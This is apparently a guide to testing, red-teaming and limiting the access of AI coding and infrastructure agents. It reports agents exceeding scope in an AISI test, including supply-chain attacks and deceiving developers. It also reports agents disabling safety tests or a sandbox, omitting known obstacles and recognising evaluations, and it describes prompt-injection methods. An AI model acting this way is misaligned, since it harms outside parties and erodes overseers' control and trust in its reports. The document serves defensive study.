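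Evaluators need to check whether an agent succeeded without relying on its own account. Jarmak describes 1,750 trials of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its trials but had solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an external check. Checking only the final state can also miss violations, since an agent might switch off a failing safety test, make its change and switch the test back on. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends measuring the steps an agent takes, including violations of its constraints, as well as the outcome. In July 2026 AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone should read at least a sample of the records, including those of successful runs.

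### How much 300 clean runs prove

An agent may handle the same request differently the second time, so the company has to run its tests repeatedly. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.99%. After 300 runs without a failure, the company can therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 1%, at 95% confidence. The agent handles 2,000 tasks a week, so it could pass all 300 tests and still fail about 20 times a week.

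A shortcut gives almost the same answer: divide three by the number of clean runs.

| Runs with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures at 2,000 tasks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 a week |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 a week |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 a week |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 a week |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 1 a year |

These are upper bounds. An agent that passes 300 tests may be much better than the table suggests, but the tests can't distinguish it from a worse one. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks, or twice a week in production, has a 74% chance of passing all 300 tests. If the company wants to be confident that its agent will delete a database less than once a year, it should keep the agent's credentials away from the backups instead of trying to run 300,000 tests.

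The number of runs can also overstate the evidence. The company might reach 300 by running 30 scenarios ten times each. If the agent always fails in some scenarios and never in others, the nine extra runs of each scenario add no information, and the table's row for 30 applies. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers, who can reuse any attack that works.

Showing that a model can do something takes far fewer runs than showing that it rarely does it. According to Engadget, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts, but one success would have been enough to establish the ability. If a model took no unauthorised action in 12 runs, the true rate of such actions could still plausibly be as high as 22%.

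### From a passed test to live work

The company should set the threshold before it sees any results, and base it on the harm it can tolerate. Suppose it can accept one bad change a month reaching production, and its reviewers miss one bad change in ten. The agent may then propose about ten bad changes a month out of some 8,700 tasks, a rate of 0.12%. Demonstrating that rate takes about 2,600 runs without a bad change. The company also needs to test the reviewers' miss rate, because the other figures are unreliable if it is a guess.

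A team that sets a pass threshold in advance can still cheat by accident if it retests until the agent passes. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the team makes a trivial edit after each failed attempt and starts again, the agent has almost a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts, even though it hasn't improved. The team should record every attempt and reserve some unused scenarios for the final test.

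The next step is a read-only trial on real work. The agent receives the same requests as the engineers and writes its proposed changes, but nobody applies them. Its read access should exclude passwords and keys. Engineers do the jobs as usual, then compare the agent's changes with their own. A three-week trial would give the example company 6,000 realistic tasks, including odd requests that a test designer would be unlikely to think of. The trial cannot show what happens after the agent's change goes live, and there may be no attacks during those three weeks, so it supplements the attack tests.

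After the trial, the company should extend access gradually, as ASD's ACSC and its partners advise, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand it or roll it back. The company should retest the agent whenever it changes the model, the standing instructions or a tool, even if the change looks minor. Adding web search alone can move an agent from the medium tier to the high tier, as with the diagnosis agent.

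### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and, in September 2026, published an evaluation of how often the model exceeds its scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI gave the model a security test inside a simulation and watched for supply-chain attacks on software outside the test's scope. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people build into their own products. The simulation touched no live systems, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity.

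GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. AISI then reworded the instructions to explicitly limit the scope to a list of local systems, but Astra still sometimes completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

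The model often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The same thing can easily happen in an organisation that runs an agent overnight and has a script answer its questions so that it can keep working. If no authorised person is available to approve an action, the harness should block it.

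AISI measured the 29.2% rate in scenarios built to give Astra an opportunity to attack, which a company's routine tasks seldom do, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Astra would attack someone during ordinary work. Because the classifiers were missing, the result is also a poor guide to the product that customers use, though a good guide to what the model may attempt if those classifiers fail. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, meaning that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its environment was not real. This could lower the rate if the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or raise it if the model attacked more freely because it thought nobody could get hurt.

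OpenAI reports the opposite ranking across its own alignment evaluations, in which Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* gives some of the figures, from a simulated deployment on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra produced about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol. It never tried to get round an automatic review safeguard, compared with a 5% rate for Sol.

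Both sets of results could be correct, because Astra may behave better in everyday coding and worse in the unusual situations where an attack would help it finish its task. OpenAI's figures are more relevant for the documentation agent, which never encounters such situations. I would give them less weight for an agent with credentials and open network access, because a single attack on another company could outweigh thousands of well-behaved edits.

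### The release OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, the day AISI published its findings, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been aiming to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

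GPT-6.1 Astra was also better at complex tasks than its predecessor and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up before a job is complete. Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and persisting when a task "hits friction", in a statement quoted more fully in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. A single score for overall quality might well have shown an improvement, but OpenAI found the regression because it measured scope separately.

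The decision is good evidence that a release gate can hold against commercial pressure. OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a more capable model while competing with Anthropic for business customers, although GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, which made waiting easier. The public statements give no numerical threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set the threshold in advance. The gate also applied only to public release, and agents used inside a frontier developer can do damage without a launch. ITPro notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

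Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. The improvement was apparently uneven. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, the document of test results that accompanies a model, which found the new model more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles it knew about. Users who rely on the agent's summary of its work still have to check that summary.

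### Do release gates work?

A release gate is a rule that forbids an organisation from deploying a system, or giving it more access, until the system meets stated conditions. The argument for gates depends on four assumptions: that tests reveal what the system can do, that test conditions resemble actual use, that the system in production is still the one the organisation tested, and that the organisation will hold back a system that does not meet the conditions. If all four are true, a dangerous system is unlikely to get through.

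Tests often fail to reveal a model's full ability. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as the models' minimum capabilities, and a larger budget, a better harness or a human guide might have improved them. Evaluators can also disagree about what counts as hard, so relying on one score can lead readers to underestimate a model. The testing firm Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra real attack tasks against current software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the firm's report, states that the model solved none in the "Elite" tier, although it improved substantially on the easier ones. OpenAI, however, had rated Astra Critical, partly because the model had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

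A test can also overstate a model's ability. In the Zero Energy test, a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip part of the intended route, according to Help Net Security. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature, and no defenders were watching. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

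Coding benchmarks have similar problems. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro give an agent problems from real software projects and run tests on its solutions. If a project's repository is public, the model may have seen the published solution during training, and its score may partly reflect memory. The grading tests can also be wrong. They may accept broken code because they check too little, or reject correct code because it lacks a detail that wasn't in the problem description. Jarmak sets three conditions for trusting a score: the benchmark matches the intended work, the model has not seen the solution, and the checker rejects incorrect answers. The example company can meet these conditions with fairly little work by using its own past tickets, which no outside model should have seen, and having an engineer inspect a sample of the grades. It should use public scores only to choose which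 models to test.

The assumption that test conditions resemble use is harder to defend, because models can sometimes recognise a test. The six agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how evaluators will grade or reward it, and says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, according to the card that Mowshowitz quotes. In an experiment AISI published in April 2026, an open-source agent in one of the institute's isolated test environments identified the institute, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures.

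A model that recognises a test may pass it without being safe, but a failure is still informative. When GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope in OpenAI's tests, OpenAI could refuse the release without knowing whether the model had recognised them. Comparing two models on the same tests may not cancel out the tests' flaws, because the newer model may also be better at spotting the tests, and would then look safer without being so. A read-only trial helps more because the requests are real, though an agent may still notice that nobody ever applies its changes. The company should therefore compare the agent's behaviour after deployment with its test results, and treat a large difference as a reason to withdraw access.

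The system can also change after it passes evaluation. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* hub lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, models it had already released. Customers can retest after an announced update, but an unannounced one, or a change to the vendor's harness or filters, leaves no trace in the customer's repository. Where the vendor allows it, the company should fix the exact model version and use the contract to require notice of changes.

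It could also run a set of 100 standard tasks every night. This would quickly expose a model that had become much worse, but it is a weak check on rare failures. If the failure rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, the share of nights with at least one failure would rise from about 10% to 39%, and it might take weeks to be sure the rate had changed. In production, the same increase would mean ten failures a week instead of two.

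OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a threshold can bind, at least when the people in charge want it to. An adopting organisation faces less publicity and may find it easier to make an exception for a late project. Who may overrule a gate is a governance question, but part of the solution is technical. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from an effective gate, which connects the decision to a point of enforcement. At the example company, the pipeline could reject deployment requests from any agent whose exact combination of model, instructions and tools lacks a current passing result. An engineer in a hurry would then have to change the gate openly instead of ignoring a failed test.

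## Red-team exercises

An evaluation measures how often the infrastructure agent fails in situations that someone at the example company thought to test. A real attacker will look for other situations, and a red team imitates that search, adapting its approach to the system's responses.

Red-teaming overlaps with two older practices, vulnerability scanning and penetration testing. A vulnerability scanner compares software with a catalogue of known flaws. Penetration testers try to break into a system, mostly through conventional weaknesses such as unpatched servers and stolen passwords. At the example company, a scanner might report an outdated library on the machine that does the trial runs, and a penetration tester might use that library to take over the machine. A red team might get the agent to open a network port without exploiting any software flaw. An evaluation would then repeat that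 attack 300 times to measure how often it works. The red team's own results are a poor guide to the success rate because the team keeps changing its attacks until one works.

### Harmful actions rather than harmful text

Red teams that test chatbots mostly judge what the model writes, such as whether it explains how to build a weapon, but an agent can do serious damage without writing anything objectionable. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the attacker's repository contained no malicious code. Its setup instructions looked normal, but the software failed on first use and recommended an initialisation command, which fetched the attacker's code from the internet. An agent that ran the command to fix this apparently ordinary error gave the attacker control of the developer's machine. Someone who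 read only the repository and the agent's messages would have found nothing wrong.

A red team testing an agent needs records of its tool calls, network connections and changed files. The records also prevent false alarms by showing when an agent quoted a planted instruction in its summary but did not follow it.

In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) planted a harmless script that prints two unique markers, along with an instruction to run it. To confirm that the action took place, they counted an attack as successful only if the agent ran the script and both markers appeared in the output.

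### Rules and attackers

Suppose the example company gives three people two weeks to attack its infrastructure agent. Before they start, they agree in writing which systems they may touch, who can stop the exercise and what they must do if they find a real password. They work in a copy of the pipeline containing fake customer records and decoy keys, which open nothing and raise an alert when someone uses them. The copy must have no route to other companies' systems, because the agent could cause harm there that the team didn't intend, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

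The copy should also resemble the real repository as closely as possible. Day and colleagues advise testers to commit planted files to the repository's history, because the agent's routine check for recent changes otherwise flags them, which lowers the measured success rate. Testers should leave out security warnings that the real repository lacks.

The team then decides which attacker to imitate. An outsider can file bug reports and publish web pages but has no account at the company. An insider, such as an engineer without production access, can assign tasks to the agent and comment on proposed changes, and may ask it to do something the engineer is not allowed to do. A third kind of attacker controls a software library that the company uses, and may never have heard of the company. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) cites research on a worm that infected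 more than 400 packages on npm, the public registry of JavaScript code. The worm steals cloud keys and installs hooks that run it again when a developer starts an AI coding session.

### Where untrusted text gets in

The team should list everything the agent reads that an attacker could write, including bug reports, the titles of proposed changes and the comments on those changes. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes attacks through all three on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. In many of these set-ups, opening a proposed change starts the agent automatically, so the attack doesn't require an employee to make a mistake. The agents posted the stolen credentials in a comment or a code change, where the attacker could read them. GitHub's agent had three layers of protection, and a researcher got past all of them.

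Configuration files are another entry point, and agents are designed to treat them as instructions. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how researchers at Forever Security exploited websites' ability to save files to a user's Downloads folder without permission. When the user later opened OpenAI's Codex in that folder and gave it any task, Codex ran the attacker's software in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code followed a different planted file about half the time. Because the attacks differed, the two figures can't be used to rank the products. The results suggest that the example company's team should spend a few days logging what the agent opens instead of relying on a diagram of what it is supposed to read.

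HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査* gives some evidence of how often real attackers try this. It summarises a search of 145 million items on GitHub by researchers at the security firm Radware and the Technion, an Israeli university. They found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems. About two thirds were notes that development teams had left for their own agents, and 43 were attacks on other people's agents. When the researchers tried those 43 attacks on five models, four never complied, and the small and fast gpt-5.6-luna followed 8.

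Hidden attacks of this kind still seem rare, but a search for hidden text cannot find an attack written in plain view, such as the one in the Mozilla demonstration. The result for the small model matters because companies tend to use cheap models to sort large numbers of bug reports. A red team that attacks only the company's best model may therefore be testing the wrong one.

### What counts as success

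The team defines success for each attack before trying it. For the planted bug report, success could mean that the agent reads the text, that its proposed change opens the port, or that the port opens in the copy of production. Recording whether each of these happens shows which defence worked.

Day and colleagues separate the first two stages. Their attack success rate is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the planted file, multiplied by the share of those sessions in which it then obeys the instruction in it. When they planted the instruction in source code, the success rate fell from 38% two folder levels below the top of the repository to 8.5% four levels below, partly because the agent opened the deeper files less often. That protection would disappear if an engineer asked the agent to read every file.

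The example company has a third stage, human review. Suppose the agent opens every bug report, obeys the planted instruction in 20% of them, and the reviewer misses 10% of the resulting changes. The attack then succeeds in 2% of attempts (1 × 0.2 × 0.1).

The team should also record harmful actions that it did not try to cause, because a checklist limited to the attacker's instructions would miss them. Forever Security tested the coding tool Cursor with a web page that hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to (Help Net Security, *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, 2026).

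### The arithmetic of repetition

Even a 2% success rate matters, because an outsider can file as many bug reports as the company will accept. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 2% and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
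|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of a break-in over 100 attempts below 5%, the company needs a success rate of no more than about 0.05% per attempt. Showing this would take about 6,000 failed attacks, far more than three people could write in two weeks.

Repeated attempts at an attack are rarely independent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate across five malicious tasks of 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, independent of the others, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The 80% figure suggests that some attacks almost never work, however often the attacker repeats them.

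The attacker's odds therefore depend on where the 2% comes from. If a planted report has a 2% chance of working each time the agent reads it, sending it 100 times gives the attacker an 87% chance of at least one success. If 2 wordings in 100 always work and the other 98 never do, repeating one wording gains nothing, and the attacker has to keep writing new ones. The formula leaves out learning on both sides. Real attackers vary their wording and drop what fails, and a reviewer who has seen ten requests for the same port will probably ask where they are coming from.

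### New attacks against known ones

The success rate also depends heavily on whether attackers have designed their attacks for the specific system they are targeting. The best-known evidence comes from the same January 2025 CAISI study. CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, workplace chat and banking. In each scenario the agent receives a legitimate task and comes across data containing instructions for a malicious one. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to known attacks.

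The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model, using only some of the office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the remaining office tasks. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking scenarios, so an attacker would not have needed to know exactly what the agent's job was.

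The 81% figure is out of date because the model is two years old and developers have since trained their models to resist such attacks. Later work supports the wider point that good results against known attacks don't guarantee good results against new ones. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI agent can be compromised*). Every model was hijacked at least once, but with roughly 20,000 attempts per model, that is little indication of how hard each one was to break. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and that more capable models were not consistently more secure.

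Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were also particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A red team that borrows a collection of attacks should therefore find out which models those attacks worked on. If they were weak models, a strong model may resist every attack in the collection and still be vulnerable to others.

Software can do part of the search for new attacks. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) use a language model to write attacks and improve the model with feedback from each attempt. Most attempts fail, and the model can't learn from the fact of failure alone. Their method therefore compares the agent's actions with the sequence of tool calls that would complete the attacker's goal. Suppose the goal is to find a customer file, copy it and send it out. If one planted text has no effect and another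 gets the agent to find and copy the file, both attacks have failed, but the model can learn from the second. On AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, the method's success rate was 77.1%, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automatic method.

The method requires someone to specify the malicious goal and the steps towards it in advance. A company's own team can easily do this for threats it has already thought of, but the software will not identify goals the team has missed.

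### Rating the findings

After two weeks, the red team at the example company might report three weaknesses:

| Finding | Success per attempt | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's bug report gets a port opened in the copy of production | 2% | High |
| An engineer without production access gets the agent to reveal a decoy key from the trial machine | 5% | Critical |
| Text in a library's documentation makes the agent add a misleading comment to the code | 60% | Low |

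The attack that works most often is the least serious, because a misleading comment is easy to correct. The attack on the key is the most serious, because a real key from that machine could give an insider lasting access to production. The tasks in CAISI's study also varied in seriousness, from sending an innocuous email to stealing large files and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends looking at the success rate of each task as well as the average.

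The company cannot leave these ratings to its vendors. Techzine reports that Anthropic rated the severity of its version of the credential theft through GitHub at 9.4 out of 10. Google paid the researcher $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 after first calling the problem a known architectural limitation.

An October 2026 finding by the security firm Adversa led to a clearer disagreement. Adversa tested GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, in a mode that does not ask for approval. As Heaton recounts, researchers asked the agent to read a web page containing scrambled instructions that safety filters could not read. The agent unscrambled the instructions and followed them. The contents of a file of production passwords reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts,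 and two others refused. Under the automatic setting, the user neither chooses the model nor sees which one is running.

GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability, saying that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. Vendors had given similar replies before. In October 2025, according to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Microsoft rejected a report about a related product because the behaviour fitted the design of workspace trust, the prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder. Anthropic and Microsoft gave the same reason for declining Forever Security's reports about their built-in browsers.

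The vendors have a reasonable case. A vulnerability usually means that software failed to enforce an intended limit, and in Adversa's test the user had given the agent access to the file and turned off the approvals. GitHub applies a similar idea in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A report about its cloud-based coding agent should show the agent reaching something outside its assigned repository, so GitHub does not have to pay for every piece of text that fools a model.

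But the argument relies on users making a choice they can hardly make well. They can't read scrambled text on a web page, and under the automatic setting they don't know whether they have the model that refuses. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that a coding agent is unusable in a folder it doesn't trust, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". GitHub's classification may be right for deciding whom to pay, but a customer's passwords are stolen either way, and GitHub's refusal makes the finding more urgent because a fix may not be coming. The example company should rate such a finding by what the agent could reach, and take the production passwords off the machine.

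### Repair and retest

The quickest fix is to add a warning to the agent's standing instructions. Day and colleagues tested this by planting an instruction in the documentation of ten repositories and asking an agent to summarise the code. They ran 1,000 sessions with a warning not to execute scripts or commands found in repository files, and 1,000 without it. The warning cut the attack success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%, and in 17% of sessions the agent cited the security policy before declining.

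That is a large effect for one line of text, but a 10.2% success rate is still high if the attacker can try again. Over ten independent attempts, the warning would reduce the chance of at least one success from 95% to 66%. The researchers also caution that the warning would fail against an attacker who rewrites the instruction to avoid triggering it. They tested one open model, gpt-oss-120b, in one harness with one kind of attack, so the effect may be quite different in size in Claude Code or Codex.

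Fixes outside the model usually last longer. The company could have the pipeline reject any new open port that a network engineer has not approved, whatever the bug report contains. It could also replace the trial machine's key with one that gives read-only access to just the settings needed for a comparison.

The retest should include the original attack and new versions of it, preferably from someone who did not design the repair. Suppose the planted bug report got the agent to propose the open port in 20% of attempts before the repair and in none of 30 attempts after it. If the repair had done nothing, only about one in 800 sets of 30 attempts would have no successes, so the repair has almost certainly helped. But the attack's success rate could still be nearly 10%, so the company should add the attack to its standard evaluation.

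### Internal, external and automated teams

An internal red team knows where the passwords are and which shortcuts people take under deadline. It can also test again as soon as a fix is ready. But its members may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the system. If everyone at the example company regards the bug-report summaries as internal text, the team may not think to attack through them.

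Outsiders don't have those assumptions, and a competition like Gray Swan's brings together hundreds of people with different ideas. But the company has to spend time explaining its systems to them and will probably want to show them only the copy. An outside team that gets two days and no documentation may find less than an average insider would.

Automated attacks take little effort to repeat and can run every night. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA all have in-house AI red teams that automate part of their work. Two of the tools are free. NVIDIA's garak runs a large set of known attacks against a model, much like a vulnerability scanner. Microsoft's PyRIT can also use one model to attack another over several turns. Neither tool has built-in information about the key on the example company's trial machine, so a person has to define the goals and connect the tool to the agent's actual environment.

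Under Google's framework, customers and the developer share the work of red-teaming. The developer can attack the model far more thoroughly than a customer can, but it has no access to the customer's bug reports, reviewers or credentials. For a small company, the continuous red-teaming in Microsoft's benchmark realistically means running automated attacks after every change and having people attack the system once or twice a year. It would make sense for the example company to use its own staff for the first exercise and pay outsiders after fixing what they find, since staff will find the obvious problems cheaply.

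### When the red team finds nothing

Suppose the second exercise ends without a successful attack, and a manager concludes that the agent is safe. This conclusion assumes that the red team looked for serious weaknesses, that it would probably have found one if there were any, and that it found none. The results are on record, and the list of attackers and entry points can be used to check what the team looked for. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the team would have found a serious weakness if there were one.

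A clean red-team report is weak evidence that an agent is secure if the team was unlikely to find a serious weakness. Suppose that before the exercise the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a serious weakness. If the team would find such a weakness 70% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to 23% (0.5 × 0.3, divided by 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5). If the team would find it only 10% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance only to 47%.

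The company can roughly estimate the red team's detection rate by planting weaknesses. Before the exercise, someone outside the team might leave a decoy key in a log, give the agent an unnecessary permission and switch off one of the pipeline's checks. A team that misses two of the three has probably missed other weaknesses too. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than accidental ones, so a perfect score is less informative than a poor one.

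Zhu and Yang warn that low measured risk in weaker agents may reflect a limited ability to complete tasks rather than resistance to attacks. If an agent fails to steal a file because it loses track halfway through, a better model may complete the theft, so the company's next upgrade could make the agent more dangerous. The record of tool calls helps to show whether an agent resisted the attack or began to obey and got stuck.

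Even when a good team finds no problems, its report covers only the system it tested and the attacks available at the time. Before CAISI's red team started, 11% was the best available measure of how often an attack on that version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would succeed. The model's weaknesses were the same before and after the exercise. If an agent can delete customer data, the company should therefore plan for an attack eventually succeeding and limit the agent's access accordingly.

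## The limits on what an AI agent may reach

An agent's permissions set which data, tools and systems it may reach, and the systems that receive its requests enforce them. A database, for example, first authenticates a request by establishing who sent it, then authorises it by deciding whether that sender may take the requested action. The database cannot give different permissions to senders it cannot distinguish, so an agent that uses an engineer's login gets all of the engineer's permissions.

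### Whose identity the agent uses

Suppose Dana, an engineer at the example company, asks the infrastructure agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The agent could work under Dana's login, its own identity, or both.

| Arrangement | Entry in the log | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Dana read the service's settings | Anything Dana may do |
| Own identity | Infrastructure agent read the service's settings | Anything the agent may do, whoever asks |
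| Both identities | Infrastructure agent, for Dana, read the service's settings | Only what both Dana and the agent may do |

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, describes this as a common pattern. If a database disappears overnight, the log shows the employee's name. An opinion piece, FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, points out that such a log doesn't show whether the employee started the action, the agent acted on the employee's behalf, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The company also can't cut off the agent's access without locking the employee out.

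Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems, but anyone who can assign it work can then use it as a confused deputy. An intern who is not allowed to read production settings could ask the infrastructure agent to read them, and the intern would not appear in the log.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out borrowed logins. He decides whether an agent should use only its own identity or also carry a user's name by asking whom it works for. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, so it runs as itself, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. An infrastructure agent usually works for a particular engineer, so each request should carry both the agent's name and the engineer's. By the same test, the example company's clean-up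 agent, which runs on a schedule, should have only its own identity.

Including the identities of both the agent and the person who assigned its task in each request stops the intern, but not the planted bug report. Dana assigned the task in which the agent reads the report, so the agent's next request carries Dana's name. The request passes because both Dana and the agent may propose network changes, and the check doesn't cover the stranger who wrote the instruction.

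The names in the log are reliable only if nobody can forge them. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also recommend that the organisation keep a registry of approved agents, refuse any agent or key missing from it, and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. The comparison matters because agents are easy to create and forget. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group, lists identities left behind by retired agents among the risks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Kantara also describes "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change while its authorisation stays the same. The example company would cause this whenever it upgraded the model but kept the old permissions.

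### Credentials that can leak

An agent proves its identity with a credential, but the common kinds are weak proof. An API key is a fixed secret that a program sends with each request. A bearer token may also specify what its holder can do, but it works for anyone who has it. NIST observes that organisations often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs, which coding agents read.

Attackers also target stored keys in bulk. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, and decrypted some of the variables its customers had stored. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of affected workspaces at about 100,000 at most, or 1.85% of the total. The intrusion began at 07:28 UTC on 20 October, and Railway's engineers learned of it six and a half hours later. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026),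 written for customers of the database company Prisma, explains that such variables often hold database passwords and cloud credentials. Anyone with a connection string for Prisma's Postgres database can read and write the whole database, and creating a new string does not disable the old one.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a leaked one. An identity service checks the agent, then issues a token for the current job that expires within minutes. If a company replaces a key once a year and the key leaks on a random day, a thief can use it for six months on average. A 15-minute token that leaks at a random moment can be used for seven and a half minutes on average.

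Short token lifetimes are excellent protection against someone who finds a token in last week's logs. They are much weaker against an attacker who is waiting for the token, since software can use it within seconds of stealing it. In Adversa's test of GitHub Copilot CLI, the password file reached the attacker's server after 28 seconds.

Binding the token to one machine helps against an attacker who acts before the token expires. The machine that runs the agent creates a pair of linked keys and keeps the private one. The identity service records the public key in the token. The machine then signs a short statement with every request, and the receiving system rejects the request unless the signature matches the key in the token. Someone who copies the token but not the private key cannot use it. NIST names a standard for this, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which can mitigate many kinds of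 token theft. Thakker cautions that the agent in effect holds a long-lived secret if the same environment contains a refresh token, which programs use to obtain new short-lived tokens.

A credential proxy is a separate program that keeps credentials away from the agent. The agent sends the proxy a request without a credential. The proxy checks which agent is asking, obtains a credential for that one call, attaches it and forwards the request. The agent sees only the reply, so it cannot print the credential even if an injected instruction tells it to.

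Thakker describes several ways companies get this wrong:

- The proxy attaches credentials to any request the agent makes, which turns the proxy itself into a confused deputy.
- The proxy forwards the caller's own token to other systems, and each of them becomes another place to steal it.
- All the agents share one credential behind the proxy, so the logs can't distinguish them.
- The vault that stores the secrets runs on the same machine as the agent.

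Even a well-built proxy protects only the credential. If the agent may delete backups, an attacker who hijacks it can delete them through the proxy without ever seeing the credential. The proxy therefore needs its own list of permitted requests and destinations for each agent.

### A decision for every request

Many systems check permissions when a program starts and reuse the result. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a support agent that works this way. Its operator adds a scheduling component from another company, and an attacker compromises that component. The agent then keeps using its start-up permissions to reach account-management functions that should have required a fresh check.

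Per-request authorisation checks permission each time the agent makes a request. A central service, which the agencies call a policy decision point, receives the agent's identity, the person's identity, the proposed action and the resource. It then applies written rules to approve or refuse the request. The model has no part in the decision, so a persuasive bug report cannot change the rules. The report can still influence what the agent requests, and the service will approve a harmful request if the rules permit it.

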